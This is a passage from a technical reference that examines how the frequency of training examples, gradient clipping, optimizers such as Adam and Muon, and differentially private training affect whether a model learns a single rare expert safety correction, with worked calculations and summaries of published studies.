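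With small batches of 250, the expert's comparison comes up three times in 1,200 steps, or about once every 400. If its effect fades within 400 steps, the three exposures never add up, and only the last one matters. A comparison that appeared in the final few steps would then have more effect than one that appeared early in each pass. Fine-tuning on comparisons differs from pretraining in many ways, so the effect could last for many more or far fewer steps.

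### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are still more accurate about common things than rare ones. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on recently coined Korean words. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points for each logarithmic unit of a word's mentions in a large body of text, after allowing for the word's age. These mention counts are only a rough guide to what was in the models' training data. In a controlled experiment, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on these facts rose quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

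A model's recall of a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears in training. The 1-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) recalled frequent facts better overall, but it gained 8% on facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and lost 5.2% on facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of the number of exposures because there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact.

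#### Why larger models keep more

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. The rarest version of a task appeared about once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they could solve instances they had never seen.

The explanation is that a small model forgets what it learns from a rare task, because common tasks keep producing large gradients that overwrite it. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks well, so their gradients shrink and what it learned from the rare task survives until that task next appears. Models also learned less when the same total number of rare examples arrived in bunches up to 100 batches apart. This fits the conjecture by Souly and colleagues that separate gradient steps have more effect than copies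 in one batch.

Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. Each feature has a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × how much the feature matters to that task

The model keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a feature's value in a task multiplied by the task's share of the data. A feature worth 1 in a task that makes up 0.1% of the data has a utility of 0.001. The model would drop it in favor of a minor feature worth 0.01 in a task that makes up half the data, which has a utility of 0.005. Unless the developer builds severity into the loss, it does not affect utility, and the model can fail to keep a rare safety correction because it uses the space for small refinements to common answers.

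The rare tasks each had 5,000 different training instances, so the results do not show that a large model would learn from a single instance.

#### Learning from a single exposure

One recent result does show learning from a single exposure, on artificial data. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random 100-bit strings, whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, and counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can only memorize them.

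Larger models needed to see a string fewer times to memorize it. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. After the switch, the largest single-layer model, which had 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization, meaning that a model gets better at memorizing new strings by memorizing many others.

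Chang and colleagues had found no such improvement. In their experiments, one exposure to a fact had about the same immediate effect early and late in pretraining, but a larger effect in a larger model. The two studies used very different data, and nobody has shown which result holds for safety corrections. Although the one-layer models learned quickly, they had forgotten the original set by the end of training on the new strings.

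For ordinary text, a single exposure has a weaker effect. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training setting that strengthens memorization. Increasing it lowered the loss on the endings of passages that occurred only once in the data from 3.42 to 2.94, a smaller effect than on repeated passages. The added learning can also be narrow. On a set of Turkish reasoning questions, increasing the setting raised accuracy by 7.6 points on questions the model had trained on and by 0.8 points on new ones.

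#### Different examples of the same thing

*Nothing from Something* (2026) tested how many examples a model needs before it can handle a new kind of case. It trained a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on arithmetic without the number zero, and the model did poorly on problems with zero. When 64 training examples, or 0.64% of the data, involved zero, accuracy passed 60%, and with 1,024 it passed 90%. A model first trained on ordinary text needed fewer examples.

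In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that trained repeatedly on one statement of a fact were much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts than models that trained on varied examples. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts helped, even though none of them showed the fact being applied. Training three times on one comparison is more like repeating a single statement than training on varied examples.

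A developer can get an early sign of how readily a model will learn a particular example. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) measured how far the loss on a text falls after one gradient step on it. In four of the datasets, between 39% and 78% of the texts that models later memorized had a larger drop than other texts with a similar starting loss. A developer could run the same test on the expert's comparison with one gradient step, but a large drop would not show whether the model later forgets the comparison or applies it to rephrased requests.

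### How the learning rate favours some examples over others

The learning rate also affects which examples a model learns. Where the loss curves upwards like a bowl along some direction, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If ηλ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the one before. When a network trains on all its data at every step, the largest curvature often rises until ηλ is about 2 and then stays there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

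Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, studied which examples benefit from training at the edge of stability. They trained a small network on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks and tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, unusual images with correct labels, and typical images with wrong labels. When a run reached the edge of stability, they split it into two branches. They kept the learning rate the same in one branch, which stayed at the edge, and halved it in the other, which left the edge.

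With a squared-error loss, the branch at the edge learned the unusual and mislabeled images faster, and the typical and boundary images more slowly. A group of images benefited only if its gradients pointed together along the steepest direction and did not fade during training. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers kept the unusual images equally unusual but made each one differ in a random direction.

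The loss function determined which group gained. Under cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that language models use, an example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident of the recorded label. The unusual images soon stopped producing large gradients, and only the mislabeled group kept its advantage. This is another form of Feldman's outlier problem, since training favoured examples that the model kept getting wrong, whether or not their labels were right. Correct and false safety labels that contradict the rest of the data could both gain in the same way.

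It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuning a language model. Kwag and colleagues used small networks and trained on all the data at once, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. They also studied groups of 50 examples. A single comparison has no others pushing the model in the same direction, so a high learning rate may help it only by making the steps larger.

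## Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping makes some training steps smaller. The term covers two operations, one of which reduces the effect of a rare correction far more than the other.

### Batch clipping and per-example clipping

Batch clipping averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, then shortens the average if it is too large:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, τ / ‖g‖)

Here g is the average gradient, ‖g‖ is its size, and τ (tau) is the clipping threshold, the largest size allowed. Clipping never changes the direction of the average, and it does nothing when the size is below τ. Developers use batch clipping in ordinary training, including for language models. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, trace the importance of clipping to recurrent networks, an older design in which gradients can suddenly become very large. *Why Gradient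 Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that clipped training can converge arbitrarily faster than training with a fixed step size, under a looser assumption about the smoothness of the loss than theorists usually make.

Per-example clipping shortens each example's gradient gᵢ before averaging over the B examples in the batch:

clipped average = (1/B) × sum over i of gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With threshold C, no example can contribute more than C/B to the average. Differentially private training uses this operation.

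### The running example with a threshold of 1

Suppose the expert's comparison has a gradient of size 20 in one of the three steps that include it. The other 249 gradients are each smaller than 1, and their average has size 0.3.

Without clipping, the correction's gradient contributes 20/250 = 0.08 to the batch average. If it points at right angles to the rest, the average has a size of about 0.31. This is well below the threshold of 1, so batch clipping changes nothing. Per-example clipping cuts the correction's gradient from 20 to 1, which reduces its contribution to 1/250 = 0.004, and leaves the other 249 gradients unchanged.

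Batch clipping takes effect when the whole batch has large gradients. If the other 249 gradients averaged to size 3, the total would be about 2.99, and clipping would shrink every example's contribution to about a third. The table, calculated for this reference, shows both batches.

| Batch and method | Correction contributes | The rest contribute | Correction relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
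| Ordinary batch, no clipping | 0.08 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Ordinary batch, batch clipping | 0.08 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Ordinary batch, per-example clipping | 0.004 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| Large gradients, no clipping | 0.08 | 2.99 | 2.7% |
| Large gradients, batch clipping | 0.027 | 1.00 | 2.7% |

Batch clipping shrinks the whole step but keeps the correction's share of it, so the correction still contributes less. A common kind of request appears in hundreds of steps and loses little if clipping shortens a few of them. The correction appears in only three, so if clipping cuts one of those to a third of its size, the correction loses 22% of its total contribution.

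Batch clipping is also a weak defence against a malicious example, because it preserves each example's share of the average gradient. In the ordinary batch, a single gradient would need a size of about 240 to push the average over the threshold. A gradient of size 500 would contribute 2.0 to the average, compared with 0.3 from all the others combined. Clipping would reduce these contributions to 0.99 and 0.15, so the malicious example would still largely determine the direction of the step.

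### Why rare examples have large gradients

An example's gradient is large when the model's prediction disagrees with the recorded label. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give the formula for a simple linear classifier. For the parameters belonging to the recorded label, it implies:

size of gradient = (1 − p) × size of the input

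where p is the probability that the model assigns to that label. A common example that the model predicts with 95% probability has a factor of 0.05. A rare one with a probability of 1% has a factor of 0.99, about 20 times as large. A mislabeled example of a common kind can also have a factor of 0.99, since the model confidently predicts something else.

DPO gives all comparisons equal weight at the first step, so the correction's gradient is unusually large at that point only if its two answers differ in an unusual way. As the model learns the ordinary comparisons, their weights fall, and the correction's gradient becomes larger relative to theirs. Per-example clipping would therefore probably reduce the correction's gradient more in the second and third passes than in the first.

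Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the effect on handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, which left two or three in each batch of 256. Without clipping, the average gradient for the 8s started at size 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Within ten passes through the data, the average gradients for all digits had dropped below size 1, and the model ended with 97% accuracy on the 8s.

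With per-example clipping at a threshold of 1, the gradient for the 8s began at 116 and took 50 passes to fall below 20. Clipping slows learning on these examples, so their gradients stay large and continue to be clipped. Final accuracy on the 8s was 93%, a modest loss of four points, but 500 images of the same digit reinforce one another, and a single example has no others like it to reinforce it. Clipping combined with noise, as in differentially private training, lowered accuracy to 77%.

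Rarity matters here mainly because it tends to make gradients large. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, give a bound on how far clipping can shift the average gradient of a group of examples:

clipping bias ≤ average over the group of max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

This is 20 − 1 = 19 for the expert's comparison, which is a group of one, and zero for the other 249. On a census dataset with twice as many men as women, private training lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for men and 2.8 for women. On another dataset with equal numbers of each, it lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. Men had larger gradients in both datasets, though they were not the smaller group in either. Xu and colleagues therefore give each group its own threshold.

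The threshold in private fine-tuning is often so low that clipping affects many more than the unusual examples. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) reports that clipping shortened every gradient at every step in experiments with GPT-2 on text generation, and about 20–60% of gradients in several classification tasks. When every gradient exceeds the threshold, each example contributes exactly C/B, so a surprising correction has no more influence than a comparison the model has nearly learned. Raising the learning rate makes the steps larger again but leaves the correction's share at 1/250.

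An obvious remedy is to raise the clipping threshold. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that this helped most when the learning problem was hard, for example because the privacy budget was tight or the starting model was weak. Hard examples then had especially large gradients, and a low threshold discarded a disproportionate part of those gradients.

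### What the most-clipped examples contain

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, recorded which examples clipping affected most often. Zeroth-order optimization trains a model without computing gradients directly, which saves a great deal of memory. At each step, the program picks a random direction u and measures each example's loss after moving the parameters slightly forward and slightly backward along it:

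slope for example i = (loss at w + λu − loss at w − λu) / (2λ)

Here w stands for the current parameters and λ for a small distance. The program averages the slopes over the batch and moves the parameters along u by an amount proportional to the average.

Clipping in this method limits each slope to between −c and c. Ordinary per-example clipping caps the length of a whole gradient, so it treats the same gradient the same way every time. Here, the cap applies to a single number that depends on the random direction. An example with a large gradient escapes clipping whenever u happens to be nearly at right angles to it. Gollapudi and colleagues show that, averaged over directions, the method multiplies each gradient by:

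weight = 2Φ(c / ‖gᵢ‖) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1, a gradient of size 0.3 keeps 99.9% of its strength, one of size 1 keeps 68%, and one of size 20 keeps 4%. The expert's comparison would contribute 0.0032 on average, close to the 0.004 under ordinary per-example clipping. But it appears in only three steps, so its actual effect would depend heavily on three random directions.

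In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on small classification datasets. On one of these, SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Clipping raised test accuracy from 80.9% to about 83%. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled 30% of the training data, accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without. The mislabeled examples had larger gradients, so clipping reduced their gradients more often.

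Ambiguous examples also had large gradients. One frequently clipped example paired a sentence about an excavator digging a hole with the claim that a child was there, and the dataset wrongly labeled the claim as following from the sentence. In another, the sentence described people in a street with bright lights and glass buildings, and the claim was that people stood in front of brightly lit buildings. A careful reader could defend more than one label for that pair. The first example was clipped 389 times and the second 386 times, so a developer could not use the count to tell a labeling error from an ambiguous example.

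To separate the two, Gollapudi and colleagues split a training set of 1,536 examples into three parts. About 10% had deliberately false labels. Another 15% or so had their original labels, but clipping had cut them more than 375 times in 10,000 steps. The rest were easy. They then trained new models on different combinations:

| Training data | Accuracy without clipping | Accuracy with clipping |
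|---|---|---|
| Easy examples only | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Easy and often-clipped | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Easy and falsely labeled | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three | 77.6% | 79.4% |

Adding the often-clipped examples lowered accuracy by 1.1 points without clipping but barely changed it with clipping. Gollapudi and colleagues count this as robustness, but it may also mean that the model learned little from those examples, which would be a problem if they were rare corrections. The tests measured only overall accuracy, which can hide a loss on rare cases.

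Clipping also made the models overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on SNLI was about 2 percentage points without clipping, but 11 and 14 points in two clipped models. Hard examples normally produce a large loss when the model is confident and wrong, which keeps its confidence down, and clipping weakens this effect. Removing the often-clipped examples had a similar effect even without clipping. The share of predictions with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%. If a developer uses low confidence to flag unusual requests for review, fewer would be flagged with an overconfident model.

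Much of the gain in accuracy seems specific to zeroth-order training, where clipping also reduces noise from the random search direction and allows a higher learning rate. With ordinary gradients on the same task, per-example clipping raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2% in a single run.

### Whether clipping protects against wrong labels

Menon and colleagues proved in 2020 that clipping does not, in general, limit the damage from wrong labels. They studied a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, for which batch clipping and per-example clipping are the same. Clipping then has much the same effect as replacing the steep part of the loss curve with a straight line. On that line, a mislabeled example has the same influence on the model however low a probability the model gives its label. They also showed that for some datasets, random label errors can make the best classifier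 under such a loss no better than guessing.

This is a worst case, and they expected ordinary data and larger networks to suffer less. But batch clipping did little good in their experiments either. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used a threshold of 0.1 and replaced some of the labels at random:

| Chance of corrupting each label | No clipping | Batch clipping | Modified loss |
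|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

The later results with zeroth-order training fit this pattern. Gollapudi and colleagues found that batch clipping gave almost none of the improvement that per-example clipping did. Batch clipping preserves each example's share of the step, so it cannot do much to limit the influence of a bad example.

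The modified loss in the last column is Menon and colleagues' own remedy. The usual loss is −log p, whose slope with respect to p is 1/p in size, and they cap this slope at a chosen number τ. When p is below 1/τ, the example's pull on the model's score for the recorded label changes as follows:

- Usual loss: 1 − p
- Modified loss: τ × p × (1 − p)

With τ = 10 and p = 1%, clipping reduces the pull from 0.99 to 0.099, a tenth of its unclipped value. At p = 0.1%, it reduces the pull to a hundredth of that value without clipping. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) also builds on the principle that clipping must act on predicted probabilities to counter wrong labels.

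The modified loss protects against wrong labels by giving very little weight to labels that the model considers very unlikely, but an expert's correction is often such a label. If a model gives a refusal a probability of 1%, the modified loss reduces the correction's influence by a factor of ten, and the reduction is larger for behaviour the model is even less likely to produce. Ordinary clipping keeps that influence constant, so it protects less well against errors but lets the model learn more from the correction.

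### How clipping changes what the model converges to

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, showed that whether longer training can make up for clipping a correction depends on how training uses the data. If every step uses the full dataset, the threshold of batch clipping has only a minor effect on convergence. But if steps use random batches, as in nearly all training, clipped training is not guaranteed to reach the true optimum, however small the steps.

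Per-example clipping can move a model away from its optimum because the gradients there add up to zero without each being zero. Suppose the expert's comparison pulls a parameter one way with a gradient of 20, and the other 249 comparisons each pull it the other way with a gradient of 0.08. The two sides nearly cancel, so without clipping the parameter would stay about where it is. Clipping each gradient at 1 reduces the expert's pull to 1 but leaves the opposing pull at about 20. The parameter then moves away from the expert's correction until the opposing pull has shrunk to about 1, and further training keeps it there.

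Batch clipping can cause a similar imbalance between batches. It preserves the correction's share within a step, but if the batches with the correction have unusually large gradients, clipping shortens those steps more than the rest. This does not happen in the running example because the average gradient stays well below the threshold.

### Optimizers that speed up rare examples

So far, each step has been proportional to the gradient. In practice, developers train language models with optimizers that rescale the gradient before each step, which can help the models learn from rare examples.

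Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the problem with plain gradient descent. In a simplified model, each class of example has its own parameter, and the distance left to its best value after t steps is:

remaining distance = (1 − α × π)^t × starting distance

where α is the step size and π is the share of the data in that class. With α = 1, a class that makes up half the data halves its distance in one step. A class that makes up 0.1% needs about 693 steps. A much larger α would speed up the rare class but make training unstable on the common one.

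Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, so all parameters move by roughly similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small. Kunstner and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They proved that the loss on a class falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on how common the class is. Under plain gradient descent, the loss falls in proportion to 1/(π × t), where π is the class's share of the training data and t is training time, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss.

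In their experiments with a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency. They also built an image dataset in which half the examples came from 10 common classes and half from about 10,000 classes with five examples each. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed size, which resembles very strict batch clipping, did much less to close the gap than rescaling each parameter's gradient separately. These results mainly concern how well the models fit their training data.

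Muon, a newer optimizer, splits the gradient of each parameter matrix into independent directions of different strengths, then sets all the strengths to the same value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that common facts normally dominate the strongest directions, so equalizing the strengths lets a model learn rare facts nearly as fast as common ones.

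The test used questions about invented people. The training data had 32,768 classes, one for each person. The largest class had 196,608 questions, and the 16,384 smallest had six each. A model with 160 million parameters soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common classes with every optimizer. On the rare classes, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. On ordinary web text, a model of the same size reached a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps.

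In the best case, these optimizers could even undo per-example clipping. If the expert's comparison is the only example that affects some parameter, clipping makes that parameter's gradient 20 times smaller, but Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is also 20 times smaller, so the parameter moves as far as it would without clipping. Muon would do the same for a direction in the gradient matrix that comes only from the correction.

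A real correction probably gets a much smaller boost. Refusing one family of requests involves many of the same parameters as answering similar harmless ones, and the other 249 gradients determine the typical size in those shared parameters. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that facts occupy separate directions, which they found roughly true of 3,000 facts in one Llama model, but they did not test refusals. In differentially private training, the noise reaches every parameter, so a clipped correction would rarely be the only influence on one. A mistaken flag with its own direction would get the same boost as a correct one.

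## Differentially private training

Per-example clipping limits how far one example can move a model in a single step, but an example that appears in enough steps can still change the model noticeably. Differentially private training also adds random noise to every step, which hides most of what any one record contributed. This reduces accuracy somewhat, but it provides a mathematical limit on each example's influence over the whole training run. The limit applies to an expert's correction as much as to a private medical record, so it also restricts how much one correction can change the model.

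### The guarantee

A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any outcome:

Pr(outcome, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome, trained without the record) + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped. An outcome can be any fact about the finished model, such as whether it refuses a certain request. The probabilities come from the randomness in training.

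Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome. The limit is a factor of 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Delta (δ) is a small probability added on top of that limit, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov set to one in a million. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives 1 to 10 as the typical range of ε in practice. Even a budget of 8 offers real protection. In the paper's analysis of one training method at that budget, an attacker who has narrowed the search to 18 equally likely people cannot identify the one in the data with more than 50% confidence.

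The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the training data again. If private training has kept a correction from detectably changing the model, no prompt can recover it.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which dates from 2016. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Every example enters the batch independently with the same small probability. In the running example this is 250/100,000, or 0.25%. Over 1,200 steps the expert's comparison appears three times on average, but it has a 5% chance of never appearing at all.
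2. **Clip.** The program applies per-example clipping with threshold C.
3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to the total for every parameter. These numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** The program divides the noisy total by the batch size and moves the parameters as usual.
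5. **Account for the budget.** Each step could reveal a little about the data, so a separate calculation keeps track of the total ε spent. Training has to stop when it reaches the limit.

In one formula:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

The noise is proportional to C because one example can add at most C to the sum. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 250, the noise in any one direction typically shifts the average by 0.004, as much as the expert's clipped gradient does.

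Berrada and colleagues give a rough rule for the total budget:

ε ≈ B × √T / (σ × N)

T is the number of training steps and N is the number of examples. Doubling the noise halves the privacy loss, and training for four times as many steps doubles it.

### What counts as one record

The meaning of a guarantee about one record depends on how the developer defines a record. For the expert's flag, the record could be the single comparison, a stretch of text containing that comparison, or everything the expert has submitted.

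VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has a differential privacy guarantee that applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical report *VaultGemma* that one sequence can hold several short documents or only part of a long one. Two copies of the same sequence in the training data count as separate records, and the sampling procedure could include one document up to seven times. Someone whose details appear in many documents therefore has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that user-level privacy would be the better choice where developers know which data belong to which user.

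Under user-level privacy, everything from one person counts as one record, and training clips that person's combined contribution. Suppose an expert writes forty comparisons to correct how a model handles a dangerous family of requests. Example-level privacy would count these as forty records, whose effects can add up. Under user-level privacy, the expert can't get past the limit by writing more comparisons, so other people would have to report the same problem for the correction to have more influence.

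### The most that one correction can do

Take "the model refuses the request that the expert flagged" as the outcome. Without the comparison, its probability is 1%. Ignoring δ, a budget of 2 gives:

refusal rate with the comparison ≤ e² × 1% = 7.4%

The correction's memorization score can be at most 0.064, and the developer needs 0.89. The same limit applies to every rephrasing of the request that the model would refuse 1% of the time without the correction.

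Several records can do more. Adding k records is the same as adding one record k times, and each addition can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. The total factor is therefore at most e^(kε), a rule known as group privacy. (The extra probability δ grows too, to at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ.) Getting from 1% to 90% takes a factor of 90, so the number of records must satisfy:

k ≥ ln(90) / ε ≈ 4.5 / ε

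| Budget ε | Highest refusal rate after one record | Fewest records that could reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 45 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3 |
| 4 | 55% | 2 |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 1 |

The guarantee also limits how fast the chance of a helpful answer can fall, and that chance has to go from 99% to 10%. This limit raises the minimum to 6 records at ε = 1 and 56 at ε = 0.1, but doesn't change the other minimums.

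These figures, calculated for this reference, assume that each comparison is a separate record and that a privately trained model without any of them would refuse 1% of the time. They ignore δ, which makes little difference. A δ of one in a million would add less than half a percentage point to the maximum refusal rate, even with 45 records at ε = 0.1. Each figure is a minimum and may not be enough. At ε = 2, the developer cannot reach a 90% refusal rate with fewer than three records, and might not reach it with three.

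Feldman derived a more general limit: under (ε, δ)-privacy, no memorization score can exceed e^ε − 1 + δ. At ε = 0.1 the cap is about 0.105. Once ε exceeds 0.69, the formula gives a number above 1 and no longer restricts anything. A second result stays useful for longer because it starts from how well the rest of the data predicts the label:

Pr(model gets a singleton right) ≤ e^ε × Pr(likeliest label, given the rest of the data) + δ

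With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, a private model gets at most 27% of singletons right on average. Feldman's proof requires only a weak form of privacy that protects labels but not inputs. For a preference comparison, this would protect which answer the expert preferred, but not the prompt or the two answers. The model needs to learn that preference, so weakening the guarantee in this way would not help the model learn the correction.

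### When noise hides a correction that the guarantee allows

At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow a single comparison to raise the refusal rate from 1% to almost 100%, so it doesn't rule out any change the developer wants. The noise added during training may still keep the model from learning the correction.

Suppose that the correction's clipped gradient has size C and points in the same direction each of the three times it appears. Its total push is then 3C. All 1,200 steps add noise in that direction, each with standard deviation σC. Because the noise in different steps is independent, it partly cancels, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

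signal-to-noise ratio = 3C / (σC × √1,200) = 3 / 34.6 ≈ 0.09 when σ = 1

The model's random drift in the direction of the correction's push would typically be more than ten times as large as the push itself. About 12 records pushing the same way would match the drift.

The calculation assumes a constant learning rate and ignores the other comparisons, which would offset some of the random drift but might also undo some of the correction. A noise multiplier of 1 is more than a budget of 8 requires in such a short run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training had an ε of 6.23, even though it used a multiplier of 0.8, a larger share of the data in each batch and more than ten times as many steps. A developer with a budget of 8 could therefore use less noise, but even a quarter as much would give a ratio of only 0.35.

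The rough rule from Berrada and colleagues also gives an ε of 0.09 for this run with σ = 1. The actual ε would be higher because the rule leaves out a factor that grows as δ shrinks. Both formulas estimate how easily one record can be detected in the finished model, and the purpose of a small ε is to make that difficult.

Larger batches improve the ratio. With ten times the batch size and the same three passes, training takes 120 steps, so it adds noise fewer times and the ratio rises to 0.27. At the same noise multiplier, privacy loss rises by about the same factor as the ratio, so larger batches help only developers whose privacy budget has room for the increase.

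#### What private models learn from new facts

In experiments, language models also learned little at privacy budgets where the guarantee is loose. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 science articles and 124 on AI, all chosen so that GPT-J's original training data could not have contained them. The model then wrote an article for each title, and a second language model checked what share of its claims the real article supported.

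| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |

At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate about the AI topics than a model that had never seen the articles. Its training loss still fell steadily, so a developer watching the loss would have thought it was learning. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often each fact occurred. Private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under the stricter privacy budgets they did not learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

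The private models made more false statements, often repeating the same ones, rather than just leaving out what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads the model's probability over more possible next words. Human reviewers confirmed the pattern on 30 AI articles at ε = 16. Among the better articles, they judged that the sources supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

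The automated scores differed by only a few points, and one of the differences (ε = 16 on the AI articles) was not statistically significant. The automated checker also often disagreed with the reviewers. Still, ordinary fine-tuning gained only about five points on the AI articles, and private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lost all of that gain.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the clearest large-scale test of differentially private training because its developers applied the method to all of pretraining. The model has 1 billion parameters, and its privacy guarantee for each 1,024-token sequence is ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in ten billion. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61.

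Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but the model can generally supply it if many sequences contain it.

The first half of this description is stronger than the formal guarantee, which still allows one sequence to make an answer 7.4 times as likely. A model that would otherwise give the answer 10% of the time could give it up to 74% of the time. But the noise makes such a large increase very unlikely. The published settings imply that each sequence appeared in about four steps. By the same calculation as before, this gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.02, so around 48 sequences would have to push in the same direction to match the noise.

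VaultGemma's loss of knowledge shows up on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The gap was smaller on a test of social common sense, where VaultGemma scored 46.2% and Gemma 3 scored 49.3%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole difference. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues put VaultGemma's overall performance roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

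They also tested whether the model could reproduce its training data by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its data.

Most of those samples probably occurred only once or a few times. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. This time VaultGemma completed 7.6% of about 14,500 passages word for word. Gemma 2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters and a similar training recipe, completed 10.9%.

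This is consistent with the guarantee, because with five separate copies at ε = 2, group privacy allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Diwan and colleagues could not check how often the passages occurred in VaultGemma's own data. The result is encouraging for a developer with a correction to teach. The private model reproduced only about 30% less of the repeated text than the ordinary one, so a correction that appears in many records can survive private training even when a single record has almost no effect.

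### Which groups lose the most accuracy

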